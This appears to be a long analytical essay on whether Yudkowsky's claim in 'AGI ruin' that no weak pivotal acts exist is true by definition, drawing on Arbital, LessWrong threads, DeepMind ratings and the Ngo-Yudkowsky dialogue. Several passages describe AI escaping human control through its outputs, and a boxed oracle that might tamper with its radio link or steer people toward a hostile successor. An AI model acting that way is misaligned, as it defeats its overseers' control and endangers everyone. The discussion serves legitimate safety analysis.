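# Is the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts true by definition?

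## The claim and the terms it uses

In writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that makes a large and lasting improvement in humanity's chances of surviving such AI, usually by stopping others from building a dangerous system. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous, and that people cannot already carry out without it. If someone found one, developers could build a harmless AI, use it once to remove the danger, and then take as long as they liked to work on the harder problem of making powerful AI safe.

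In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denied that any such act exists. The denial is item 7 in a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. Some readers object that he has only defined his terms so that nothing could satisfy them. If they are right, item 7 gives no reason to think that powerful AI must be aligned, meaning given goals or dispositions that keep it from doing great harm even when it could.

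Item 7 combines three conditions. The AI must be passively safe, meaning that it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. The act must be strong enough to prevent a rival AGI from destroying the world a year later. It must also be something people cannot do today without the AI. Yudkowsky, whose own phrase is "pivotal weak act", holds that nothing meets all three.

It helps to write this out. Let *S* be the set of acts that some passively safe AI could carry out, *P* the set of acts that stop every other AI from destroying the world, and *H* the set of acts that people can already carry out on their own. The claim is then

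*S* ∩ *P* ⊆ *H*

or, in words, any act that is both safe in this way and strong enough is one that people could do already. Yudkowsky also believes that people cannot do any such thing at present, because they face opponents of roughly their own ability who do not want to be stopped. With that addition (*P* ∩ *H* is empty) the third condition drops out, and what remains is the blunter statement that *S* and *P* have no member in common. Much of item 7 reads like the blunter statement. The two are worth keeping apart, though, since somebody could think that governments are able to stop AI development by agreement, and so reject the addition, while still accepting that no weak AI could do the job for them.

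### What "weak" means

The word "weak" describes the AI, not the act. In *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the asker proposed self-replicating nanobots that would find and eat dangerous AIs, and took "weak" to mean politically unalarming. Another user replied that in a weak pivotal act the AI is, by definition, safe because it is weak, so an act that would end in catastrophe if the AI were unaligned does not qualify. The asker agreed and added that, under this definition, a weak pivotal act was very hard to find and probably impossible.

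Yudkowsky contrasts passive safety with the safety of a nuclear reactor core, which avoids meltdown only while engineers actively maintain the properties that prevent it. An aligned superintelligence would be safe in the same way as the reactor. It could kill everybody, but its builders would have succeeded in making it not do so. A passively safe system would do nothing terrible even if its builders got its goals completely wrong.

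He thinks systems stop being passively safe at a low level of capability. In item 10 he writes that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat at any realistic level of capability, and that a much smarter system could probably escape human control merely by producing outputs for humans to look at. So confining a very smart system does not make it weak in his sense. His standard for alignment is modest. In the list's preamble he says he would accept a powerful AGI that did some pivotal piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. The choice in item 7 is therefore between a system too weak to do great harm and one that somebody has aligned to at least that rough standard.

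### Why a harmless machine is not enough

This matters because Yudkowsky thinks competition prevents the first developers of AGI from simply building something harmless and stopping there. The chips are everywhere, researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, and he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they gain time, but weaker ones eventually catch up unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

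Item 5 applies this to weak systems. He writes that a sponge is very passively safe, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research (the laboratory of the company now called Meta) from destroying the world six months later. He has met many proposals to use AI only for some task that sounds harmless. He finds that nearly always either the task needs powerful thinking that is not passively safe or, more commonly, doing it leaves every other developer free to carry on. His example in item 7 is to deploy GPT-4, then OpenAI's forthcoming language model, on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop anyone.

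From this he concludes, in item 6, that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to carry out one very large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Aligning a weak system is then no achievement in itself, because people need an aligned system that can carry out that task.

A fundraising post by MIRI (2017) gives more of the steps in the same reasoning. MIRI worked backwards from a good long-run future. To reach it, people need a stable period in which to think and to solve the full alignment problem without hurry. They must first end the "acute risk period", the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity. MIRI expected that this would take some new technology, and that AGI would be the most likely way to develop it soon enough. It thought the project doing so should build a "minimal aligned AGI". A note added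 to the post explains that this does not mean "minimally aligned". The builders should work as hard as they can on alignment and also give the system no more ability than the task requires. A weak pivotal act would let them skip the alignment work, at least until the danger had passed, but according to item 7 no such act exists.

MIRI has since moved away from that plan. In a later strategy update, it reported that in 2023 it had turned to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and by 2025 it had published a draft of one (MIRI 2025). This does not contradict item 7, because a treaty that governments could negotiate and enforce without any AI would be an act in *H*, and so not a weak pivotal act, however effective it proved. The change is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's additional belief in 2022 that people could not solve the problem by themselves,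 although MIRI still thought success by this route very unlikely when it wrote the update.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "burn all GPUs" to convey how large a pivotal act has to be. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run most AI systems. In his scenario, an AGI designs nanomachines that spread over the planet, find the chips and destroy them.

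He does not propose this as a plan. The machines would have to work in an immensely complicated open environment, which would make the AGI controlling them needlessly hard to align. He had also written in late 2021 that he could see a less difficult pivotal act, which he did not name. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required. If it were an exact estimate, he says, burning the chips would be the minimal pivotal task and therefore the correct answer, and he could no longer say that he does not advocate it.

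Yudkowsky also chose the example for rhetorical reasons. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will treat as respectable, so he picked an example that he could disown when people took offence. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, he added that he wanted to be frank that such acts are frightening, since a vague proposal can easily sound less frightening than it is. The phrase matters to the argument in item 7 because he uses it to test alignment proposals. When somebody offers a clever way to align an AI, he asks whether it would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his experience, the proposed system either cannot do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align.

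### Where "pivotal act" comes from

The term is older than the list. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (Raemon, 2022) traces it to a 2015 article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas in AI alignment. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, first heard people discuss it in 2020 and saw it spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021, including one between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky on how difficult alignment is.

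Arbital's *Pivotal act* now defines the term as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and asks readers not to stretch it. The word "positive" is a later addition. Until November 2021, a pivotal event could be good or bad, and the article's examples included an unaligned AI that takes over the universe. This caused confusion when people asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, a contributor rewrote the article so that "pivotal act" meant only the good events and "existential catastrophe" meant the bad ones. Item 7, which came seven months later, uses the term in the new sense.

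The article explains the idea with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace appears. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. The article gives no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, and it lists some cases as borderline, such as a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are clearly not pivotal, because they don't change the deck.

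Arbital's definition is wider than the second condition in Yudkowsky's item 7, which requires that the act actually prevent other AGIs from destroying the world. One of the Arbital article's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of research takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, and their existence does not by itself stop anyone else from building an AGI, but the article counts the event as pivotal because it changes the odds so much.

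The two texts also use different time spans. Arbital's is a billion years. In *AGI ruin*, the act must hold off other developers for a period given variously as six months, a year, two years or three. Raemon complained of people who apply the term to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One commenter on the post suggested reconciling the short periods with the long one by counting a delay if it comes with a plan for using it. If a second plan would secure the future provided humanity survives for six years after AGI, then six years of safety is enough. Without a second plan, the acute risk period resumes when the delay ends. Destroying every chip factory in the world would fail for this reason, since companies could rebuild the factories or develop better algorithms that run on older chips.

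### How strong the claim is

Yudkowsky opens his list by saying that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple methods that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that, without it, they will find those methods in time and get them right on the first attempt that matters.

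In item 7 he writes with none of this caution. He says nobody has named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists", and adds that there is no reason why it should. He offers no proof, but argues that it takes a lot of power to keep every other AGI from coming into existence, and that anyone who cannot do this unaided must be relying on a system that can work out things they were not close to working out themselves. His wording in item 11 is softer. There he writes that such acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them", which reports an unsuccessful search and leaves room for a later discovery.

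The disclaimer and item 7 can both be true if they concern different things. The disclaimer is about the difficulty of alignment, which Yudkowsky thinks people could overcome with enough time and unlimited retries. Item 7 is about a way around alignment, and he ties it to "the current world", with its many rival developers and plentiful chips. On this reading, which is probably what he meant, item 7 covers every possible act, but only under current conditions. That is still a much stronger claim than that nobody has found a weak pivotal act yet, and the item's last sentence ("There are no pivotal weak acts") is unqualified.

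### Three complaints

People who object to item 7 tend to treat three complaints as one, but a good answer to one complaint may not address the others.

The complaint is that the claim is true only because of what its words mean, as "No bachelor is married" is. If "too weak to be dangerous" and "strong enough to stop everyone else" exclude each other in the same way, then item 7 only tells us how those terms are defined. The LessWrong user with the nanobot proposal seems to have been pushed some way toward this view, since they went from hopeful to "probably impossible" after learning a definition and no new fact about nanobots. To answer the complaint, a defender of the claim has to describe a coherent world, perhaps one very unlike ours, in which a weak pivotal act exists.

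Other critics object that no evidence could count against the claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection to Yudkowsky's wider case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though not to item 7 itself. No evidence can count against a statement that is true by definition, but defenders can also protect a statement about the world from evidence, for instance by finding a new reason to disqualify each counterexample. So showing that Yudkowsky's side would never accept a counterexample does not show that the claim is true by definition. To answer this objection, defenders need to say in advance what would change their minds.

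Finally, someone may accept item 7 but think it is beside the point. Critch quotes it and writes that he believes it is correct, but he prefers to aim for what he calls a pivotal outcome, a safe state of the world that many actors bring about together. He expects a single laboratory planning to do everything alone to create more dangerous relations with other laboratories and with militaries. He admits that the joint route requires solving many coordination problems, and that humanity may not solve them. This disagreement is over whether the acute risk period can end without a single decisive act by a single AI, so neither clarifying what item 7 means nor testing it would settle the matter.

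## The case that the claim is true by definition

In 2022 a reader quoted item 7 in a question thread on LessWrong and asked whether anyone could be so confident of it, since it is hard to prove a negative. But some negatives are easy to prove because they are true by definition. We don't have to inspect every triangle to know that none has four sides. If item 7 is also true by definition, Yudkowsky's confidence is easy to understand.

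No critic seems to have argued in full that the claim is true by definition, though several people have made parts of the case. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2021, somebody asked whether anything except solving the alignment problem would count as pivotal. After seeing Arbital's definition, a participant concluded that every outcome that is both pivotal and good depends on solving alignment. Another replied that "pivotal" was a technical term with constraints on what it covers, but that the definition did not limit it to solving alignment.

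A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complained that Yudkowsky and others keep dividing continuous scales into two categories. According to the commenter, they start with pivotal acts and then call AI systems "strong" if they can perform one and "weak" if they cannot. If the terms are defined this way, weak systems cannot perform pivotal acts by definition.

Item 9 states that the builders of a safe system must run it at a level where it could kill everybody but has been designed not to. In 2026 a LessWrong writer who reviewed the whole list called this item "kind of a truism" but disputed item 7 on factual grounds, which suggests that the writer did not think item 7 was empty.

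These fragments suggest three arguments, which rely on different parts of item 7 and could fail separately.

### Danger defined by power

The shortest argument uses Arbital's vocabulary. Arbital calls both pivotal acts and existential catastrophes "astronomically significant events", and describes an "advanced agent" as one with enough cognitive capacity to cause such an event, whether good or bad. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the related phrase in its title to mean AI smart enough that people need to start applying alignment theory to it. So "advanced" seems to mean both "able to change the far future" and "in need of alignment". A weak AI is one that needs no alignment, so "weak" would just mean "not advanced".

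Now suppose that some weak AI could perform a pivotal act.

1. It could cause an astronomically significant event, so it is advanced.
2. It is weak, so it is not advanced.

That is a contradiction, so no weak AI can perform a pivotal act. The proof uses no facts about chips, laboratories or governments. It would still be valid if a pocket calculator could end the acute risk period, because the calculator would then count as an advanced agent.

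A critic can find more support in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, which introduces advanced AIs as machines potent enough that the safety methods meant for them become relevant, and that they can be decisive in large-scale events. One reader asked whether a system had to meet both conditions, since they thought either should be enough and expected some edge cases to meet only one. A weak pivotal act would be such an edge case, because the AI would be decisive without needing special safety methods. A definition that combines the two conditions cannot describe it. Another reader concluded that an advanced agent need not be very smart, and that "advanced" just means "can impact the world a lot".

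The same article's list of abilities that make a system advanced includes "pivotal material capabilities", an open-ended category that covers whatever turns out to matter. Its examples are infrastructure that quickly copies itself, strong mastery of biology, and nanotechnology. According to the article, a program that can predict how proteins fold, work backwards to design new ones, and engineer its way from there to molecular machines already has potentially pivotal capabilities, however well or badly it does at everything else. Any level of engineering skill that is enough for this counts as an advanced-agent property because it is enough. So if somebody proposed using a narrow protein-design program to carry out a weak pivotal act, and were right that it would work, the program would count as advanced because it worked.

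The trouble with this argument is in line 2. In item 7 a weak system is one that lacks the ability to do great harm. Write *G* for "able to perform a pivotal act" and *B* for "able to cause an existential catastrophe". Arbital's advanced agent is then anything that satisfies

*G* or *B*

and *G* does imply "*G* or *B*" by logic alone. But nobody can get from "*G* or *B*" to *B* without some further premise. A system that could save the world and could not wreck it would be advanced in Arbital's sense and passively safe in the sense of item 7. It would also be a counterexample to item 7. To make the proof work, a critic has to show that Yudkowsky means "not advanced" when he writes of something weak enough to be passively safe.

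Arbital's treatment of the word gives some reason to doubt it. The article says that "advanced agent" has no neat definition, and that the list is meant to predict which cognitive thresholds lead to which real-world abilities, and so to which alignment problems. Its main example is the off switch. An AI has no reason to stop people from switching it off until it knows that it is a computer with an off switch and that being switched off would make it less likely to achieve its goals. It must also be able to choose actions by working backwards from its goals across many subjects. Neither requirement mentions the fate of the world, so a researcher could find out whether a system meets them without first deciding whether it could perform a pivotal act.

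An even shorter version of the argument includes powerful AI in the definition of "pivotal act". According to the explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?*, Yudkowsky stresses that he meant an act involving the use of powerful AI. A human attack on a single AI laboratory might be a pivotal act in common usage, but not under his definition. On this account, nothing a weak AI did could count either, so item 7 would be true by definition.

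However, this does not fit Arbital's own list of potential pivotal acts. The first entry is human intelligence enhancement strong enough to make the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced, and that entry does not mention AI. Yudkowsky expects that a pivotal act will need powerful AI, and the explainer seems to have made this expectation part of the term's definition.

### If you can name it, you can do it

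Item 7 also requires that "we can't just go do that right now" without the AI. This clause seems reasonable on its own, since an act that people can already carry out gives them no reason to build anything. But combined with one answer in the 2022 question thread, it rules out every possible candidate.

The person answering first claimed that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can't do much, and in particular can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. They then wrote, "if you can name such an act, then you don't need the AI". Suppose somebody names a candidate, *a*.

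1. People can name *a*, so they can do *a* without the AI.
2. A weak pivotal act is something that people cannot do without the AI.
3. Therefore *a* is not a weak pivotal act.

The argument is the same whatever *a* is. It rules out nanomachines, persuasion campaigns and surveillance systems equally well, without anyone having to study them. It doesn't rule out acts that no one can name, but no one can offer those as counterexamples.

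This would also undermine Yudkowsky's evidence that people in his community have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to name one. If naming an act is enough to disqualify it, they were bound to fail whether or not such acts exist, so their failure is not evidence that there are none.

The answer in the thread then gives a second reason to disqualify a candidate act. If people know how to reliably stop future AGIs from destroying the world, and the act does not itself destroy the world, then "in a sense" they have already solved alignment. A successful act would be a solution to alignment, so it could not be a way around it. This is close to what the participant in the 2021 discussion suspected. But it uses the word "alignment" very broadly, since someone who melted every AI chip on Earth would have stopped the AGIs without giving any system better goals.

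The notation from the first section shows how the naming argument becomes empty. There item 7 became *S* ∩ *P* ⊆ *H*, with *P* for the acts that stop every rival. If

*S* ⊆ *H*

so that *everything* a passively safe AI can do is something people can already do, then item 7 follows whatever *P* happens to contain. Let *P* be the set of acts that cure the common cold, and it follows just as easily that no weak AI can cure a cold unless people already could. The difficulty of stopping rival developers, which Yudkowsky spends most of the item on, has dropped out.

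Whether that makes the claim true by definition depends on why someone believes *S* ⊆ *H*. If "weak" means "no more capable than people", the inclusion holds by definition. If the reason is instead that machines safe enough to run without alignment happen to be no more capable than people, the inclusion is a claim about machines that may well be false.

The answer in the thread probably meant the latter. It starts with what a safe AI could do, then moves with "In other words" to what people can name, which is a different matter. For example, anyone can name the task of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers within a second, but no one can do it unaided, while a harmless machine can. A critic could repair line 1 by taking "name" to mean "give complete instructions that people could follow without help". Line 1 would then be true by definition, but item 7 doesn't require such instructions. A person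 who proposes a weak pivotal act may leave the hard step to the AI, as long as they can say what the step is and why a system able to do it would be safe.

### Conditions added after the proposal

A definition that starts out meaningful can also lose its content little by little. Suppose that the conditions for a weak pivotal act are *C*, and that somebody proposes an act that meets them. A defender of item 7 replies with a new condition, *c*₁, which the proposal fails. The next proposal meets a condition *c*₂, and so on. After *n* proposals the conditions are

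*C* and *c*₁ and *c*₂ and … and *c*ₙ

and none of the *n* proposals satisfies them, because the defender chose each addition to exclude one. At every stage the defender can truthfully announce that nobody has named a weak pivotal act, and can go on doing so for as long as the supply of conditions lasts.

The forum question about nanobots that eat dangerous AIs can look like a case of this. The asker had often seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" but couldn't find an explanation of it, so they guessed at what ruled the nanobots out. Their guesses were that nothing ruled them out, and everybody else was wrong; that hunting down AIs was too active, if "weak" meant something like "passive"; that the nanobots would be technically illegal; or that even an aligned superintelligence could not make them accurate enough to spare other machines. The reply was that the AI has to be safe because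 it is weak, which the asker had not guessed.

A further reply added three objections. The nanobots might mutate and start eating other things, releasing them could break treaties and perhaps start wars, and a nanobot species that could compete with existing life for fuel would be much harder to make than AGI. Someone who had made a single proposal could reasonably feel that there would always be another objection.

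Still, this exchange doesn't show that anyone tightened the definition. The condition that decided the question was already in item 7, and the asker hadn't known about it. The further difficulties are reasons to expect the nanobots to fail or do damage, and nobody proposed adding them to the definition of "weak".

The asker did give up hope after learning what "weak" meant. But they called the task "very hard (probably impossible)", and people don't usually call something very hard if a definition rules it out. The asker seems to have thought that the definition set a demanding task, and then to have guessed, from what they already believed about AI, that no system could do it.

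There is better material for the critic in the gap between item 7's one year and Arbital's billion. A nuclear strike on every chip factory might well pass the shorter test, though it fails the longer one. When a participant in the 2021 discussion refused to call such a strike pivotal, another objected that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would give people between five and twenty times as long to solve alignment. (The strike would fail the third condition anyway, since governments have the missiles already.)

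Item 7 itself contains two standards. One sentence requires the act to prevent other AGIs from destroying the world, and another requires it to prevent them from coming into existence. An act that let rivals keep their AGIs but made those AGIs harmless would meet only the first standard.

So a defender of the claim could judge each proposal by whichever standard it fails. But to prove that Yudkowsky does this, a critic would need to find a proposal that he accepted as meeting one standard and later rejected under another.

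### Guarded terms

Proponents of the term "pivotal act" also have a rule against stretching it, which a suspicious reader could take as letting them reject any proposal they dislike. Arbital labels it a "guarded" term. The companion page *Guarded definition* explains that people guard a term when they expect pressure to make it cover more than it should. They reserve it for a narrow use, and stretching it to doubtful cases is then "an unusually strong discourtesy".

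The page's example is a conversation about natural selection. Alice argues that farmers' breeding and shoppers' choices are natural selection too, because everything happens within nature, and that a programme on evolutionary biology should therefore fund her paper on supermarkets. Bob and his colleagues switch to "ecologically natural selection" to have a term for birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then claims that the new term also covers supermarkets, she has broken the rule, because Bob chose it to prevent that claim.

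Arbital gives a similar reason for guarding the term "pivotal act", also involving research money. Without the guard, almost anything useful would count as pivotal. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants will be tempted to write papers they know they can finish, for instance on truck drivers losing their jobs to robotic vehicles. They can then argue that unemployment slows the economy, that a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. The article calls this a bait and switch, because applicants appeal to the fate of the world but do work that adds a little to a large pool of good things that many others also contribute to.

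The article's first example is closer to the subject of item 7. The builders of an AI do not trust it and have confined it so tightly that it can only find proofs of statements they chose beforehand in standard set theory. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the statement is provable. Someone might argue that this would advance mathematics, which helps with alignment. Arbital does not count that as pivotal, because the competition between developers would go on as before.

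But the article also says that a reader might think of a spectacularly clever use for the device tomorrow, and that MIRI would then make it a high-priority line of research. This shows that the guard was meant to let in a new example if somebody could show that it would work. It is not quite an admission that a weak pivotal act could exist, because the device is safe only because its builders have confined it so tightly, and it may not be weak at all.

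One reader, who had followed Raemon's advice to read the Arbital article, rejected the rule. They had never heard of a guarded term, and objected that nobody can make something rude just by declaring it so, because rudeness depends on a much wider social agreement. They also distrusted the article's statements about what "AI alignment researchers" had found and how they now used the word, and suspected that these researchers were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. They stopped reading and decided to keep using "pivotal act" as they heard others use it. Someone replied that this was oversensitive, since Yudkowsky had coined the term and it seemed strange to refuse to learn what he meant by it. Another person asked how people are supposed to reason about a precise idea if its name keeps losing its meaning.

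Besides the complaint about manners, the rule raises a logical worry. It forbids widening a guarded term but not narrowing it. It also gives a say over doubtful cases to the people who wanted the term guarded, and here they are largely the same people who believe that there are no weak pivotal acts. If they counted an act as pivotal only after satisfying themselves that no weak AI could do it, item 7 could never be false.

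However, nothing in the stated reason for the guard suggests that they do. The guard was meant to keep small contributions from passing as large ones, and a small contribution is no more pivotal when a superintelligence makes it. A fixed meaning also makes it harder to add conditions later, because if a defender changed the definition to exclude some new proposal, anybody could point to the difference from the published text.

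### What eight researchers made of item 7

In August 2022, two months after the list appeared, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their views of it as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight people anonymously rated the items from "agree" to "disagree" and commented on many of them. The tables sort each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement, so readers cannot follow one person's answers from item to item. Some of the eight consulted Yudkowsky's text when rating the items, and others used summaries of a sentence or two.

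Item 7 was among those that divided the team most. Its summary leaves out the condition that people can't do the act already. It states only that preventing any other AGI from coming into existence takes a lot of power, and that nothing able to do so is weak enough to be passively safe. Anyone who relied on the summary was therefore judging the broader claim that *S* and *P* have no members in common.

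Four people commented on the item. One agreed, "if by pivotal act we mean 'discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action'". Another agreed if the bar is to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and a third agreed with caveats about cooperation. The fourth disagreed outright, and thought there might be technical solutions that do not involve a highly capable general-purpose agent, or that might not require anyone to deploy even a narrow AI.

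This gives the charge some support, since two of the people who agreed did so on condition that "pivotal act" has a particular meaning, and one of those meanings includes the word "powerful". But "powerful" there describes the action, not the AI. A child can launch a missile by pressing a button, and the meaning of "powerful" alone doesn't show that no weak AI could be in a similar position. The truth of a statement also normally depends on what its terms mean. Whether a town has many tall buildings depends on what counts as tall, but after people agree on that, someone still has to look. None of the three wrote that nothing about AI remained to be found out once the meaning of "pivotal" was settled. The person who disagreed gave a reason about what engineering might achieve, so they at least took item 7 to be a claim about the world.

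The team also reported that respondents often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how serious its implications were for the risk from AGI. It thought it should have asked for two separate scores. People might answer this way because some items were true by definition and told them nothing about the risk, or because the items were true and informative but less alarming than Yudkowsky thinks. The pattern does little to show which explanation is right.

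One respondent suspected that a different claim, item 3, was true by definition. Yudkowsky argues there that people will at some point make a first critical try at running an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, and must get alignment right on that try. The respondent remarked that if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction, the statement is a truism.

This is the clearest published model for the charge against item 7. If a system is "dangerous" whenever it could decide the fate of the world, then item 7 means only that systems unable to decide the world's fate can't save the world. But the remark begins with "if", and the same person only mostly agreed with item 3, because they were not certain that a failed attempt at alignment would be as hard to recover from as running an unaligned AI. That doubt is about what would happen, and it would make no sense if the respondent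 thought item 3 was true by definition.

### What the charge has to show

Anyone can make a sentence empty by choosing suitable definitions. "All swans are white" is true by definition for a person who refuses to call any black bird a swan, but not for everyone who says it. The charge against item 7 therefore has to be about Yudkowsky's own usage. We can't tell what he meant from the thread answer, which shows how one supporter defended the claim, or from the explainer's account of "pivotal act", which shows how someone else understood the term.

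If the claim were true by definition, a weak pivotal act would be a contradiction in terms, and so impossible in principle. Yudkowsky says in his preface that the list is not about what is impossible in principle, which is slight evidence against this reading. But that disclaimer may not cover item 7, so it isn't decisive on its own.

A critic could test whether the claim is true by definition by asking Yudkowsky about an imaginary machine that can end the acute risk period but, by stipulation, can't do anyone serious harm whatever its goals. If he replied that the machine must still be dangerous because it can do something so large, he would be defining danger by power, and the claim would be true by definition. The same would follow if he refused to count the machine's act because someone had managed to describe it, or if he added a new condition that the act failed to meet. But he might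 say that such a machine would refute item 7 and that he doesn't believe anyone could build one, in which case the claim would not be true by definition.

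## The case that the claim says something about the world

Yudkowsky had already come close to taking this test. In two long Discord sessions in September 2021, nine months before he published item 7, he argued with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, about how hard alignment is. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo kept suggesting systems that might be both useful and harmless, and Yudkowsky several times replied by describing what the world would have to be like for such a system to be enough.

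Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if people could save the world with an AI that only proved theorems, without having to explain them to anyone, this would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He said he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody, but that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He thought somebody with a textbook from the future could even write a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five.

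### The aliens' bargain

Later in the session, Yudkowsky described in more detail a case where aliens offer people an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory about the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. He said there would then be "a plausible though not certain road to saving the world". Developers could try to build a shallow mind that would practise against itself and memorise a huge number of fairly simple patterns in proofs. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its wide memory and deep search might be enough to find the proof.

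We can check whether this act meets the conditions for a weak pivotal act in item 7. People can't already do it, because Yudkowsky chose a theorem that he thought was slightly beyond human reach. If somebody has proved the ABC conjecture, the aliens can ask for a different theorem. The act is also strong enough, since an aligned superintelligence could stop every other developer.

That leaves passive safety, which Yudkowsky didn't go through step by step. If the builders got the prover's goals completely wrong, it might print a false proof, but a simple program can check machine-readable proofs and reject a false one. It might also print nothing, which would leave people no worse off. To do harm, it would need knowledge of people, computers or chemistry, and we can stipulate that it has learned only about proofs.

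Item 7 is about the AI that people have to build, and here they build only the prover. So the example holds even though a critic could object that the superintelligence does the saving and isn't weak. The example also works without the superintelligence, since the aliens could promise to disable every dangerous AI project themselves once the proof arrives.

It doesn't matter that the story is silly, because a statement that is true by definition holds in every situation that anyone can coherently describe, as long as the words keep their meanings. No bargain with aliens could produce a married bachelor, for example. If "weak" and "pivotal" excluded each other by definition, the story would contradict itself somewhere, and a critic should be able to point out where. One coherent exception is therefore enough to show that item 7 is not true by definition. Refuting item 7 itself would take a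 real exception, though one would be enough, as Karl Popper pointed out about claims that something does not exist.

The remaining doubt is whether Yudkowsky used "weak" and "pivotal" in the senses that item 7 requires. If someone gave him a pivotal act that consisted only of printing a proof, he said, "I would pivot there!" He did not reply that the prover would be dangerous because so much depended on its output, as he would have had to if he defined danger by power. He also didn't argue that the act was disqualified because he and Ngo could describe it, or invent a new condition for it to fail.

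The phrase "pivotal weak act" doesn't occur in the conversation, so a critic could still suppose that Yudkowsky meant something different by "weak" when he wrote item 7. But item 7 explains the word in terms of passive safety, which fits the prover well. The Arbital article changed its definition in November 2021, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the change only stopped disasters from counting as pivotal acts.

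### Collider data and a very safe rock

Yudkowsky made similar offers about other limited systems. Ngo suggested that people pursue goals because of evolved emotions and reward signals, and that without these they would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky answered that a pivotal act requiring only superb pattern recognition would instantly become the main direction of research, as would one requiring only mathematics. He did not extend this to predicting text, arguing that an AI that can predict what a deep thinker would write next needs the general abilities that make AI dangerous.

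Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed science. Ngo thought that a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider was very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body moving around in the world. Yudkowsky agreed that it made some difference. Scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world, and they usually also have to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a collider it had neither built nor run could skip the planning. He called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He said that a pivotal act of this kind would be significantly less dangerous than building a nanomachine, but he couldn't think of one.

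Ngo proposed training AIs that would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals in the real world. Yudkowsky asked what anybody would do with such a weakened intelligence. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build "a very safe rock". Arbital gives the similar example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is absolutely safe but useless for any pivotal act.

Yudkowsky risked little by making these offers, since he was confident nobody would take him up on them. They are still useful evidence of what he means by danger, because he ranks tasks by how dangerous they are. He thinks asking an AI to solve alignment is more dangerous than asking it to design nanomachines, because solving alignment would require it to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Either task might lead to a pivotal act, so if "dangerous" meant only "able to perform a pivotal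 act", he would have no reason to rank one above the other. He hoped that people might survive by running a superintelligence only on the less dangerous task.

### The sealed oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about a confined theorem prover, the same example Arbital used to explain why "pivotal act" is a guarded term. Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob asks how much safer and how much less useful it would be than an AI that acts in the world. He says that if it were only 0.01% safer, it wouldn't be worth the loss of usefulness.

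Alice then suggests putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. Bob worries that it could tamper with the radio signal. She puts it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about people, but he thinks it could learn a lot about them from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when each one arrives. When she proposes asking it which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI, Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer people towards a hostile successor.

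So Alice falls back on having the AI prove preselected theorems, with thermite to destroy the verifier after it outputs 0 or 1. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says the system is now useless.

Alice wants to ask the boxed AI whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says that with such a box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own research would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems as well. Bob refuses, since this would give it many ways to influence the design of future AIs.

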